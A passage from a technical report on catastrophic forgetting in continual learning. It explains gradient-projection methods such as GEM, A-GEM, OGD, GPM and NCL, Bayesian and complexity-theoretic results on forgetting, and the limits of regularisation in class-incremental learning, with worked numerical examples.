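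The framework derives a penalty from a choice of what to preserve, but it cannot determine which choice is enough to keep an old skill intact. Improved EWC still compresses each old task into one matrix, which is measured at $\theta_A^*$ and then fixed. As Wiest acknowledges, this matrix is an average, so it can hide the importance of weights that matter only for some inputs, and it cannot track how sensitivity changes as the network moves away from its old solution.

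## How gradient-modulating methods redirect learning

Gradient-modulating methods change the step that training takes to lower the new task's loss, whereas a weight penalty changes the function being minimised. They rely on the approximation used earlier, that a small change $\delta$ in the weights changes an old task's loss by about $g_{\text{old}}^\top\delta$, where $g_{\text{old}}$ is that task's gradient. Plain gradient descent on the new task takes the step $\delta=-\eta g$, where $g$ is the new task's gradient and $\eta$ is the learning rate, so the old loss changes by about $-\eta\,g_{\text{old}}^\top g$. The step lowers both losses if the angle between the two gradients is less than 90 degrees, and raises the old loss if the angle is greater. In the second case, the method can replace $g$ with a nearby vector $\tilde g$ that does not raise the old loss to first order, meaning as long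 as the step is too small for curvature to matter.

### Checking each step against stored examples

Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), the method of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, keeps a small set of examples $\mathcal M_k$ from every earlier task $k$. While the network trains on task $t$, its loss on each stored set must not exceed the value it had when the task began:

$$\min_\theta\; L_t(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(\theta;\mathcal M_k)\le L(\theta_{t-1};\mathcal M_k)\ \text{ for all } k<t$$

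The constraint holds if no single step raises any of these losses. At every step, the program therefore computes the gradient $g_k$ on each stored set and looks for the permitted vector closest to $g$:

$$\min_{\tilde g}\;\tfrac12\|g-\tilde g\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tilde g^\top g_k\ge 0\ \text{ for all } k<t$$

This problem has one unknown for every weight, about 1.1 million in the network Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used for CIFAR-100. An equivalent dual problem has one unknown for every earlier task, which is at most 19 in a sequence of 20 tasks.

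Because the constraints are inequalities, they allow the losses on earlier tasks to fall. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato chose them because they expected training directly on the stored examples to overfit those examples, and because holding old predictions fixed would rule out improvement. After one pass through twenty tasks of rotated digits, GEM's backward transfer was +0.05, meaning that later training slightly improved performance on earlier tasks.

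The expensive part is computing a gradient for every earlier task at every step. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, replaced all the constraints with one. Averaged GEM (A-GEM) draws a random batch from the pooled memory and computes a single reference gradient, $g_{\text{ref}}$. If $g^\top g_{\text{ref}}\ge0$, the step goes ahead unchanged. Otherwise the program removes the conflicting part:

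$$\tilde g=g-\frac{g^\top g_{\text{ref}}}{g_{\text{ref}}^\top g_{\text{ref}}}\,g_{\text{ref}}$$

Suppose the new task's gradient is $(-2,1)$ and the old one is $(1,1)$. Their product is $-2+1=-1$, so the unmodified step would raise the old loss by about $\eta$. The squared length of the old gradient is 2, which gives

$$\tilde g=(-2,1)+\tfrac12(1,1)=(-1.5,\,1.5)$$

The dot product of this vector with $(1,1)$ is zero, so the old loss does not change to first order. Its dot product with the original gradient is 4.5, and the original gradient's dot product with itself is 5, so the new task's loss still falls at 90% of the unmodified rate. With only one earlier task, GEM makes the same correction.

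GEM and A-GEM can behave very differently when there are several earlier tasks. If the new gradient is $(1,0)$ and two old tasks have gradients $(2,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, the step would help the first old task and harm the second. GEM takes no step, because any movement along the first weight raises one of the two old losses. A-GEM averages the old gradients to $(0.5,0)$, which doesn't conflict with the new gradient, so it takes the full step. According to Chaudhry and colleagues, GEM protects better against the worst forgetting on any one task, while A-GEM gives better average accuracy.

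Both methods store old examples, so they overlap with replay, and their performance depends on how much they store. On twenty CIFAR-100 tasks, GEM's final accuracy rose from 0.487 with 200 stored examples to 0.654 with 5,120. The stored examples let the program recompute the old gradients at the current weights, whereas EWC uses Fisher values computed at the end of the old task.

### Storing gradients instead of data

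*Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that does not store examples from earlier tasks. When training on task A ends at $\theta_A^*$, the method computes the gradient of the network's score for the correct class of a training image $x$, $\nabla f(x;\theta_A^*)$. The score changes fastest when the weights move along this gradient, and stays the same to first order when they move at right angles to it.

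Orthogonal Gradient Descent (OGD) stores a collection of these gradients and converts them, by the Gram–Schmidt procedure, into perpendicular unit vectors $v_1,v_2,\dots$ that span the same space. During training on task B it subtracts from each new gradient everything that lies in that space:

$$\tilde g=g-\sum_i (v_i^\top g)\,v_i$$

A small enough descent step along the projected gradient $\tilde g$ still lowers the loss on task B, because $\tilde g^\top g=\|\tilde g\|^2$ is positive unless the whole gradient $g$ lies in the protected space, in which case it is zero.

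Like Memory Aware Synapses, OGD protects the network's scores rather than its losses, because the gradient of the loss almost vanishes on examples that the network fits well. OGD blocks movement in both directions along each stored gradient, so, unlike GEM, it also blocks changes that would improve an old task.

Each stored gradient contains one number for every weight in the network. Farajtabar and colleagues kept 200 gradients per task for a network with about 89,000 weights, or roughly 18 million numbers per task. The 200 images themselves would take about 157,000 numbers. The method avoids keeping private data, but it needs far more storage than a replay memory with the same number of examples, and the storage grows with every task.

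### Protecting the inputs to each layer

Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, found a much more compact description of the same directions. A fully connected layer multiplies its input vector $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. For one example, backpropagation gives the gradient

$$\nabla_W L = e\,x^\top$$

where $e$ is the error signal from the layer above. Every row of this matrix is a multiple of $x$, so gradient descent changes a layer's weights only along inputs that the layer has received. To protect an old task, it is enough to know which input directions the task used.

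Let the columns of $M$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the old inputs to a layer. Gradient Projection Memory (GPM) replaces each new gradient $G$ with

$$\tilde G=G-G\,MM^\top$$

Any old input is a combination of the columns of $M$, so it can be written $x_{\text{old}}=Ma$. Since $M^\top M$ is the identity matrix,

$$\tilde G\,x_{\text{old}}=GMa-GM(M^\top M)a=0$$

The total change $\Delta W$ over the whole of training is a sum of such steps, and therefore

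$$(W+\Delta W)\,x_{\text{old}}=W x_{\text{old}}$$

The first layer's output for an old input stays the same, so the second layer receives the same input as before, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer. This holds however far the weights have moved. For this reason, Saha and colleagues argue that GPM, unlike OGD, does not need a small learning rate.

The two-weight network from the start of the report illustrates the projection. Task A's loss, $(w_2-1)^2$, is the squared error of a one-unit layer with input $(0,1)$ and target 1. Task B's loss, $(w_1+w_2-3)^2$, has input $(1,1)$ and target 3. After training on A, the weights are $(0,1)$ and GPM stores the input direction $(0,1)$. B's gradient at these weights is $(-4,-4)$, and the projection leaves $(-4,0)$. Training on B therefore changes only $w_1$ and ends at $(2,1)$, the point that solves both tasks.

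Real inputs seldom fit exactly into a few directions, so after each task GPM passes a random sample of training examples through the network, collects each layer's inputs in a matrix and applies singular value decomposition. This gives perpendicular directions, ordered by their share of the inputs' total squared length. GPM keeps the fewest directions that together reach a threshold. If the singular values are 10, 3 and 1, their squares are 100, 9 and 1, so a threshold of 95% keeps two directions and a threshold of 90% keeps only one. After the next task, GPM first subtracts the part of the new inputs that the stored directions already cover, then adds directions for the remainder. Convolutional layers work the same way, with small image patches as the inputs.

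GPM's threshold sets the balance between stability and plasticity. On permuted MNIST, Saha and colleagues set it to 99% for most layers but 95% for the first, which held 87% of the weights, to leave the network more room to learn. GPM needed about one four-hundredth of OGD's memory on that benchmark. However, Saha and colleagues believe class-incremental learning requires some replay.

### Joining a penalty to a projection

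The first-order argument does not fully explain why projection reduces forgetting. Once training on an old task has converged, the gradient of its loss is close to zero, so new updates do little first-order harm for projection to remove. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) found that conflict with old gradients accounted for a negligible part of forgetting, and that projection helped mainly by keeping new updates out of the directions in which the old loss curves sharply. EWC tries to protect the same directions through the Fisher information. Both families therefore depend on similar information about the old task, but differ in whether they add it to the loss or use it to change the update.

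Kao, Jensen and colleagues (2021), in *Natural continual learning*, did both. Their method, NCL, begins with the Bayesian penalty $\tfrac12(\theta-\mu)^\top\Lambda(\theta-\mu)$, where $\mu$ holds the weights at the end of the previous task and $\Lambda$ is the accumulated precision, which records how tightly earlier tasks constrain each direction. The gradient of the penalised loss is $\nabla L_{\text{new}}+\Lambda(\theta-\mu)$. NCL then looks for the best step of limited size, but measures size by $\delta^\top\Lambda\delta$, so that a movement counts as large if earlier tasks are sensitive to it. The solution multiplies the gradient by $\Lambda^{-1}$:

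$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\gamma\left[\Lambda^{-1}\nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+(\theta-\mu)\right]$$

The first term moves the weights to fit the new task, mostly along directions that matter little to the old tasks. The second pulls them back towards their earlier values.

In the example used for EWC, where task A's curvatures are 10 and 0.1, task B's gradient at the start of its training is $(1,1)$, so plain gradient descent initially moves both weights equally. Multiplying by $\Lambda^{-1}$ turns the gradient into $(0.1,10)$, so the first NCL step moves $w_2$ a hundred times as far as $w_1$. Training still ends at $(0.91,0.09)$, as it does with EWC, because the rescaling does not move the minimum. Without the second term, the weights would also move mainly along $w_2$ at first, but they would slowly continue to B's own minimum at $(0,0)$. Kao and colleagues object to projections that only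 shrink the step in sensitive directions for this reason, since with enough training the network still reaches the new task's minimum and forgets. A hard projection such as GPM avoids the problem by allowing no movement in protected directions.

They also argue that the path of training matters as well as the endpoint. In a toy problem with two weights, they gave the penalty method an exact description of the first task, without EWC's approximations. Gradient descent on the penalised loss still made the network temporarily forget the first task. When they changed the second task's loss so that the combined loss had two local minima, descent could settle in the one where the network permanently forgot the first task. NCL started in a direction along which the first task's loss was flat, and reached the other minimum. A correct penalty can therefore fail because of the optimiser's path.

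Kao and colleagues also tested this in a recurrent network, which feeds its activity back into itself over time, on six tasks modelled on neuroscience experiments. They compared NCL with a penalty method that used the same objective and the same kind of approximation to $\Lambda$, but a standard optimiser, Adam. At the penalty strength given by Bayes' rule, the penalty method's average loss was more than ten times NCL's. Raising the strength to between 100 and 1,000 made it competitive with the projection methods. A stronger penalty gives the old tasks more weight in the objective, but it also changes the path the optimiser takes, because Adam rescales its steps using past gradients. When Kao and colleagues raised the strength only in the calculation of that rescaling, leaving the objective unchanged, performance also recovered. This is good evidence that the large, hand-tuned penalties common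 in this field work partly by redirecting the steps.

More recent work continues to merge the two families. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Garg, Kolhe and colleagues, 2026) projects each update to be orthogonal to old gradients under the Fisher information, which measures distance by how much the network's predictions change. The practical version uses the diagonal Fisher, as EWC does, so it ignores the same interactions between weights.

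### Why the guarantee weakens as weights move

A gradient describes a function at one point. Consider a network with one unit in each of two layers, whose output for an old example is $f=w_1w_2$. At the weights $(1,1)$ the output is 1 and its gradient is $(1,1)$. OGD then permits movement along $(1,-1)$. After a movement of size $t$ in each weight, the output is

$$f=(1+t)(1-t)=1-t^2$$

The output is 0.99 at $t=0.1$, a negligible change, but it falls to 0.75 at $t=0.5$ and to zero at $t=1$. The stored direction was correct at the start, but the true gradient changed direction as the weights moved, and OGD cannot recompute it without the old data.

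Farajtabar and colleagues acknowledged this. They found that large learning rates made OGD worse, and chose a rate small enough that lowering it further brought no benefit. Even so, accuracy on the first of five permuted MNIST tasks ended at 79.5%, compared with 93.2% for joint training. Some of that gap may come from storing only 200 gradients per task. In *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, Abbana Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020) proved that OGD is robust to forgetting in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealisation of very wide networks in which the output gradients stay fixed throughout training. They also studied how well the result applies in practice and stressed that this depends heavily on changes in those gradients.

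GEM and A-GEM recompute the gradients for old tasks, so their directions do not become outdated. However, they only guarantee to first order that a step will not increase the loss on old tasks, and only for the stored examples.

GPM's guarantee is stronger within a layer, because a layer's output before the non-linear function is exactly linear in its weights. The guarantee fails for $r$, the part of an old input that falls below the threshold. This part changes the layer's output by $\Delta W\,r$, which can grow as training continues, and the next layer then receives inputs that the stored directions may not cover. Saha and colleagues measured these unwanted changes on split CIFAR-100 and found that they spread more widely as the threshold fell. *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that tasks can still interfere under projection methods in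 general, because orthogonal gradients do not make the weights themselves orthogonal. This is a fair criticism of OGD and of GPM with a loose threshold, but it does not apply to old inputs that lie wholly inside GPM's protected space.

### How protected directions use up capacity

Strictly protecting earlier tasks leaves less room to learn new ones. Suppose a layer has 100 input directions and each task reserves 20 new ones. The second task can use 80 directions, the third 60, the fourth 40 and the fifth 20. After the fifth task, none remain free. $MM^\top$ is then the identity matrix, every projected gradient is zero, and the layer cannot learn anything more, however large the error on the next task. A weight penalty also makes the weights harder to change as tasks accumulate, but a large enough gradient can still move them.

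The gradient space fills faster when tasks have less in common. Saha and colleagues found that GPM constrained 78% of the space after training on five unrelated image datasets, and 76% after training on twenty tasks drawn from a single dataset, miniImageNet. They concluded that a network of fixed size could not learn hundreds of dissimilar tasks this way.

Reserving too many directions for old tasks harms performance on later tasks well before the space is full. On a sequence of 15 digit tasks, Kao and colleagues ran NCL with the projection matrices of an earlier method, which they believe overestimate how many directions old tasks need. This version did better than standard NCL on the first task, but its performance relative to standard NCL declined almost steadily with each later task.

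Large pretrained models may have more directions free for new learning. *Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that about 314 directions were still available in the most saturated layer after ten varied tasks. However, that method treats a direction as free when the model's weights make little use of it, rather than when old inputs are absent from it. Under this looser definition, directions take longer to run out, but there is no longer an exact guarantee that new learning won't interfere with old tasks.

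### Reusing directions when tasks are related

Hard projection also blocks learning where one might expect it to be easiest, on tasks that closely resemble earlier ones. *TRGP* (Lin, Yang et al., 2022) gives an example in which task 2 has the same images and labels as task 1, but every input has its sign reversed. The inputs $x$ and $-x$ lie along the same line, so the two tasks use the same directions and GPM removes the whole gradient. The network learns nothing from task 2, even though reversing the sign of the weights would solve it. The projection would remove nothing if the two tasks' inputs were perpendicular.

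*Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (2026) found a similar pattern when testing how well networks could adapt to upcoming tasks from a few examples. On two task sequences drawn from CIFAR-100, A-GEM kept its plasticity when the tasks overlapped little and lost it when they overlapped more.

One remedy is to let part of the gradient through. Saha and Roy (2023), in *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection*, give each stored direction an importance based on its singular value $\sigma_i$:

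$$\lambda_i=\frac{(\alpha+1)\,\sigma_i}{\alpha\,\sigma_i+\sigma_{\max}}$$

The method multiplies the gradient along direction $i$ by $1-\lambda_i$, where $\lambda_i$ is the direction's importance. With singular values of 10 and 3 and $\alpha=1$, the first direction has an importance of 1 and stays frozen, while the second has an importance of 0.46 and keeps 54% of its gradient. As $\alpha$ grows, every importance approaches 1 and the method approaches GPM. Saha and Roy add up the importances over tasks and cap them at 1. A direction that many tasks use will therefore eventually freeze, so the method delays running out of free directions but doesn't prevent it.

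Lin and colleagues' Trust Region Gradient Projection (TRGP) reuses old directions without changing the shared weights along them. For each layer, it measures how much of the new task's gradient lies within each old task's input space and selects the one or two old tasks with the largest share. For each selected task, it learns a small matrix $Q$ that rescales the frozen weights in that task's input space, for the new task only. In the sign-reversal example, $Q$ need only multiply by $-1$. TRGP must be told which task each test input belongs to. It also stores extra matrices for each task, although it starts from a fixed network to avoid growth. *Restricted Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual Learning* (2023) found that after 20 miniImageNet tasks, TRGP needed about fifty times as many parameters as the original network.

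Other methods do change the protected weights when the change should help the old task. *Beyond Not-Forgetting* (2022) introduced CUBER, which modifies what the network learned for related old tasks and achieved the best backward transfer among the methods compared. *CODE-CL* (2024) identifies related tasks by using matrices called conceptors to encode the space of a layer's inputs for each task, then measuring how far the old and new spaces overlap.

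Work from 2026 focuses more on when reuse is safe. *Turning Back Without Forgetting* uses prompts, which are small sets of trained numbers that adapt a pretrained model to a task. It selects an earlier task's prompt for further training only if enough of the new gradient lies in that task's gradient space and the new gradient also points the same way as the earlier task's gradient. The second condition is GEM's sign test, applied with stored gradient information. It is needed because overlap shows only that two tasks use the same directions, and the sign-reversed tasks overlap completely but require opposite weights.

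Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continual Learning of Achieving Forgetting-free and Positive Knowledge Transfer* that TRGP and CUBER transfer too little to new tasks and sometimes damage old ones. Their method gives each task a mask that selects a sparse part of the network. It aligns the new task's initial gradient with that of the most similar earlier task, and revises similar old tasks only in the classification layer, using a projection to limit the damage. Confining the revision to one layer makes it safer, but prevents new experience from improving the deeper features that old tasks rely on. The masks again require the task's identity at test time.

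*Learning in the Null Space* (2026) builds the orthogonality constraint into the form of the weights, using directions with small singular values, so that training does not have to correct every gradient. *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for language models that selects which directions of a weight matrix may change. It ranks them by weighing the expected benefit to the new task against the expected shift in the layer's outputs on old inputs. Since the original training data is unavailable, the researchers estimate that shift from a public collection of general text.

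## What mathematical theory says about learning without old data

Weight penalties and gradient projections replace the old data with a summary, such as a list of importances or a set of protected directions. When these methods fail, the summary may be too crude, or it may be that no summary of manageable size would be enough. Experiments with existing methods cannot easily separate these explanations, but researchers can prove results about a perfect summary even if nobody knows how to compute it.

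### Exact Bayesian updating

EWC approximates Bayesian updating, in which the posterior from the old tasks becomes the prior for the next one. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, proved that the exact version does not forget, under their own definition of forgetting. The definition compares a learner's predictions before and after it trains on data that it generated itself. Such data contains no new information, so training on it should leave the predictions unchanged on average. If $Z$ is the learner's current state and $Z'$ is its state after some number of these updates, the learner does not forget when

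$$q(\text{future}\mid Z)=\mathbb E\left[q(\text{future}\mid Z')\right]$$

Suppose a learner starts with a uniform prior over a coin's probability of heads, so it predicts heads with probability 1/2. If it simulates one flip from its own prediction and updates by Bayes' rule, the prediction rises to 2/3 after heads and falls to 1/3 after tails. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average prediction is still 1/2. Now suppose a second learner stores a single weight $w$, predicts heads with probability $1/(1+e^{-w})$, and updates by gradient descent with a learning rate of 1. If it currently predicts 0.8, one simulated flip moves the prediction to 0.830 with probability 0.8 and to 0.643 with probability 0.2. The average is 0.793, so the learner has drifted although it received no new data.

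Bayes' rule avoids the drift because of a cancellation. Averaging the updated posterior over the observations $x$ that the learner expects gives

$$\sum_x p(x)\,\frac{p(x\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(x)}=p(\theta)\sum_x p(x\mid\theta)=p(\theta)$$

The full theorem extends this to any number of updates and needs five assumptions:

- The model gives every observation a well-defined, finite probability once it averages over the parameters.
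- The learner updates its posterior by Bayes' rule exactly.
- Its predictions depend on its earlier states only through its current state.
- It predicts by averaging over all parameter settings, weighted by the posterior.
- The probability distributions are regular enough to allow a change in the order of integration.

Approximate methods break the assumption of an exact update. Sanati and colleagues give as examples variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior, and the Laplace approximation that EWC uses. EWC as normally used also breaks the averaging assumption, because the network predicts from one setting of its weights. In a small regression problem, Sanati and colleagues presented the same four observations in different orders. The exact posterior was the same for every order, but the results of gradient descent and of a variational method with a diagonal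 Gaussian varied.

The theorem also undermines one reason for penalising changes to weights. An exact Bayesian learner changes its parameters with every observation and still does not forget, so changing the weights does not necessarily mean losing knowledge. Zero forgetting is also not always a good target for an approximate learner. In small regression networks, training was most efficient at an intermediate level of forgetting.

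However, the theorem does not guarantee accuracy on earlier tasks, and catastrophic forgetting usually means the loss of that accuracy. A learner that never updates also satisfies the definition. The simulated data comes from the learner's own predictions, while a new task may look nothing like them. Exact updating is useful for accuracy because it ends with the same posterior as joint training, and so performs exactly as well as a jointly trained model.

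### A test of the ideal in a small network

Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023), in *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*, tried to get much closer to exact updating than EWC does. They started from the finding that variational continual learning barely improved on plain gradient descent on split MNIST with a single output head. That method describes the posterior with an independent Gaussian for each weight, and they suspected that this approximation caused the poor result.

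Their replacement was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the standard reference method for sampling from a posterior. It treats the weights as the position of a particle rolling over a landscape whose height is the negative log-posterior. The method repeatedly gives the particle random pushes and records where it goes. In the long run, the particle visits each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability.

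In each of the test's five tasks, the network had to label points in a plane as circles or squares. The boundary between the classes extended further to the right with each task. The setting was domain-incremental, so the network used the same two outputs for all five tasks. It had two layers and a hidden size of 10. For each task, Kessler and colleagues ran 20 sampling chains, discarded the first 1,000 steps of each and sampled for 10,000 more. They repeated the experiment with 10 random seeds.

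A set of samples cannot serve directly as the prior for the next task, because the sampler needs a smooth density function whose value and slope can be computed at any setting of the weights. They therefore fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the samples, chose the number of components using held-out samples, and used the mixture as the prior.

The network reached a test accuracy of 1.0 when trained on all five tasks together, but it forgot earlier tasks when trained on them in sequence. The elaborate prior did not perform noticeably better than single-head variational continual learning, a simpler method, and it performed clearly worse than the multi-head version of that method. Results on a second toy dataset were similar. Kessler and colleagues conclude that the separate output heads preserve the old knowledge in the multi-head version, and that the posterior contributes little.

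If the first four posteriors had been passed on exactly, Bayes' rule would have produced the joint posterior. Sampling from the joint posterior gave perfect accuracy, so the ideal posterior cannot have caused the failure. The error must have entered when the mixture replaced the samples, or in later sampling that relied on the inaccurate mixture. Kessler and colleagues blame the mixture, which they say removed probability from regions that mattered for the next task.

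The check on the mixture could not detect this problem. Weights drawn from the mixture were as accurate on the current task as the original samples, which shows that it described the most probable regions well. But a solution to both tasks may lie far from those regions, where the true posterior is low but not negligible. If the mixture makes the density there a million times too small, the likelihood of the next task's data must be higher there by an extra factor of a million to compensate.

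So the experiment is evidence against one practical approach to Bayesian continual learning, not against Bayes' rule. It covers only tiny networks and one kind of density estimate. Normalising flows, which are more flexible in principle, were too unstable to use. Still, the mixture could represent several groups of solutions, while EWC's diagonal Gaussian can represent only one, so there is little reason to expect a modest refinement of EWC's posterior to solve the problem in a large network.

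### Exact inference with the wrong model

Exact inference can also lose accuracy on an old task when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters fits all the data. Kessler and colleagues give an example that can be solved by hand, in which a model estimates one number, the mean of a stream of observations. The observations in task 1 scatter around −1 and those in task 2 around +1. With Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and all the data so far.

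After 110 observations from task 1, the estimate is close to −1. After another 110 from task 2, it is close to 0, which is wrong for both tasks. With 20 observations from task 1 and 200 from task 2, the estimate ends near $(200-20)/220\approx0.82$. The squared error of the mean is then about 3.3 on task 1 and 0.03 on task 2.

This does not contradict the theorem of Sanati and colleagues. The learner kept all the information its model could use, so it forgot nothing under their definition. Joint training, or training on the tasks in the opposite order, would give the same estimate. The model can represent only one mean, however well a method protects the old posterior.

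A neural network may be flexible enough to fit every task, as the small network in the sampling experiment was, but confirming this requires testing it on data from every task, which a continual learner does not have in advance. Kessler and colleagues also showed, for a network approximated as linear in its weights, that a task with much more data than its predecessors can outweigh the prior and cause forgetting. They advise against sequential inference over weights altogether, and their alternative keeps a small set of examples from every task.

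### Classes that never appear together

In class-incremental learning, the network must tell apart classes from different tasks. Lesort, Stoian and Filliat (2019) argue in *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning* that protecting old weights cannot teach the network to do this, even if the protection works perfectly.

Their network turns an input $x$ into a list of features, $\phi(x)$. Each class $i$ has its own output vector $A_i$, and the network picks the class with the highest score $A_i^\top\phi(x)$. The argument runs as follows:

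1. To classify an old image $x$ of class $i$ correctly, the network must score it higher for $i$ than for any new class $j$, so $A_i^\top\phi(x)>A_j^\top\phi(x)$.
2. During training on the old task, $A_j$ does not exist yet, so the program cannot compute the right-hand side.
3. During training on the new task, $x$ is no longer available, so the program still cannot compute it.
4. At best, the penalty preserves what the old task established, which is the ranking among the old classes.
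5. Therefore no stage of training can check the inequality or correct it if it is false.

For example, a network might classify points in a plane. In the first task, it learns a line that separates red dots from blue dots. In the second, it learns a line that separates yellow squares from green squares, while the penalty keeps the first line from moving. Neither line has to separate dots from squares.

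Lesort and colleagues also give a numerical version, in which the features are the two coordinates of a point. Task 1 has one point from class 0 and one from class 1, and training finds $A_0=(-1,0)$ and $A_1=(1,0)$. They then freeze these vectors, which is the strongest possible penalty on changing them. Task 2 has one point from class 2 and one from class 3, and training finds $A_2=(1,2)$ and $A_3=(-1,3)$.

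| Point | True class | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Score for 2 | Score for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| (0, −2) | 2 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −6 |
| (−3, −2) | 3 | 3 | −3 | −7 | −3 |

Each point's correct class outscores the other class in its task, but every point is misclassified when all four classes are compared. The vectors $A_2=(1,-3)$ and $A_3=(-2,-2)$ would have classified all four points correctly with the old vectors unchanged, so the frozen weights did not prevent a correct solution. The example is harder than usual because it trains classes 2 and 3 only against each other. If training on the new points also included the old outputs, the network could learn that these points do not belong to classes 0 and 1, but it would still have no old points from which to learn where the new classes should stop.

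A similar problem arises with the features a network learns. Suppose the first task is to tell white cats from black cats and the second is to tell white dogs from black dogs. Colour is enough for both tasks, so the network may never learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog, and a penalty can only preserve features that the network has learned.

The argument shows that the inequality is not guaranteed to hold, but it may still hold by luck, or because a pretrained network already separates the classes. The second step also depends on how the network is built. If all ten digit outputs exist from the start, training on 0 and 1 lowers the scores of the other eight on those images, and an exact posterior would carry that constraint forward. Kessler and colleagues accordingly treat class-incremental learning as compatible with exact Bayesian updating. A diagonal Fisher penalty preserves the constraint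 only weakly, because the gradients that measure importance shrink as the network's predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1. The argument therefore applies to methods that protect the boundaries between old classes, not to every method that discards the old data.

To test the argument, Lesort and colleagues trained networks on three ten-class tasks: handwritten digits, clothing and handwritten Japanese characters. They compared plain training and replay with EWC, Ritter and colleagues' block-diagonal variant of it, and Orthogonal Gradient Descent. When the network was given the task each image came from, the three regularisation methods clearly outperformed plain training. When it had to choose among all 30 classes, they did little better than plain training, while replay of 100 examples per class worked well. The comparison is somewhat unfair to EWC and its variant, because Lesort and colleagues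 tuned the penalty strengths for the easier setting and reused them in the harder one. Retuning might narrow the gap, but training would still include no comparison between old images and new classes.

### Perfect memory and computational hardness

The argument about classes applies to one setting and one family of methods, but in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-HARD*, Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020) asked what any continual learning algorithm would need to avoid ever forgetting.

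They begin with a pass mark, such as an average loss below some threshold. For each task $t$, let $S_t$ be the set of all weight settings that pass. An algorithm is optimal if, after every task, its weights lie in the intersection of the sets so far,

$$\theta_t\in S_1\cap S_2\cap\dots\cap S_t$$

and if it achieves this for every sequence of tasks in some permitted collection. The definition covers penalties, projections, replay and Bayesian methods alike, since it places no limit on what an algorithm may store between tasks.

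A small example shows why memory matters. Suppose a network has only six possible settings. Settings 1, 2 and 3 pass task A, and settings 3 and 4 pass task B. If an algorithm finishes A at setting 1 and stores nothing else, it cannot tell when learning B that setting 3 also passes A and setting 4 does not. It still could not tell if it had stored both 1 and 2. Because B could have been a task that only setting 2 passes, or only setting 3, the algorithm must remember all three settings that pass A.

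Knoblauch and colleagues call this perfect memory. Two settings that pass exactly the same tasks are interchangeable, so the algorithm only needs to be able to reconstruct one setting from each group that is still acceptable. The proof assumes that, for any group, some finite sequence of permitted tasks singles it out. It also assumes two technical conditions on what the algorithm stores. Keeping all the old data would provide perfect memory, because the algorithm could recompute the acceptable settings from it. EWC instead keeps one acceptable setting and one stiffness per weight, which amounts to guessing that the acceptable set is an ellipsoid around that setting.

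Even with perfect memory, finding a setting that passes every task may take too long. Such a setting lies in the intersection of the sets of settings that pass each task, and finding a point in an intersection is at least as hard as deciding whether the intersection is empty. For some families of sets, such as tropical hypersurfaces, which consist of flat pieces joined at angles, that decision is NP-complete. This makes optimal continual learning NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time.

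Knoblauch and colleagues also give linear regression with bounded errors as an example of a hard case, but this is doubtful. The acceptable sets in that example are defined by linear inequalities, and linear programming can find a point common to them in polynomial time. The learner's difficulty is therefore in remembering the old inequalities.

The NP-hardness result is a reason to doubt that a fast, fully general algorithm exists, but it does not establish that the problem needs exponential time or any other particular running time. Whether NP-hard problems have polynomial-time algorithms is the P versus NP question, which remains open. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the NP-complete logic problem 3-SAT requires exponential time. The refutation came with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days,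 as Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

The theory is also of little use for predicting performance on ordinary tasks, because it requires an optimal algorithm to succeed on every permitted sequence, including sequences that nobody would meet in practice. Real tasks share structure, and users usually accept a small loss of accuracy. Fitting arbitrary data exactly is NP-hard even for some very small neural networks, yet gradient descent routinely trains large ones. If the permitted tasks are similar enough, a short summary of the old ones may be enough.

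Knoblauch and colleagues use their theorem to explain why replay tends to outperform regularisation. They argue that stored examples approximate the acceptable set reasonably well whatever its shape, while a penalty fixes the shape in advance. This explanation is plausible but does not strictly follow from the theorem, since a replay memory of a few hundred examples is not perfect either.

### How task similarity and order affect forgetting

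Theoretical results can be more encouraging when they assume a specific training method and limit the kinds of task. In *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks*, Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues (2026) studied a penalty that treats all weights equally, in the limit where its strength approaches zero. In this limit, training on a task moves the weights to the nearest point that solves it. This move is a projection onto the set of solutions, which is different from projecting away from old gradients.

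In the two-weight linear example from the start of the report, task A's solutions form the line $w_2=1$, task B's form the line $w_1+w_2=3$, and the lines cross at $(2,1)$. Training on A and then B takes the weights to $(0,1)$ and then $(1,2)$, where A's loss is 1. Training on A again moves them to $(1,1)$, and training on B again moves them to $(1.5,1.5)$, where A's loss is 0.25. Each further round divides the loss by four, so repetition alone leads to the joint solution. Plain gradient descent takes the same path here, so the convergence does not depend on the vanishing penalty.

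The angle between the lines measures how similar the tasks are. If the weights solve A at a distance $d$ from the joint solution and the lines cross at an angle $\varphi$, training on B leaves the weights at a distance

$$d\,\sin\varphi\,\cos\varphi$$

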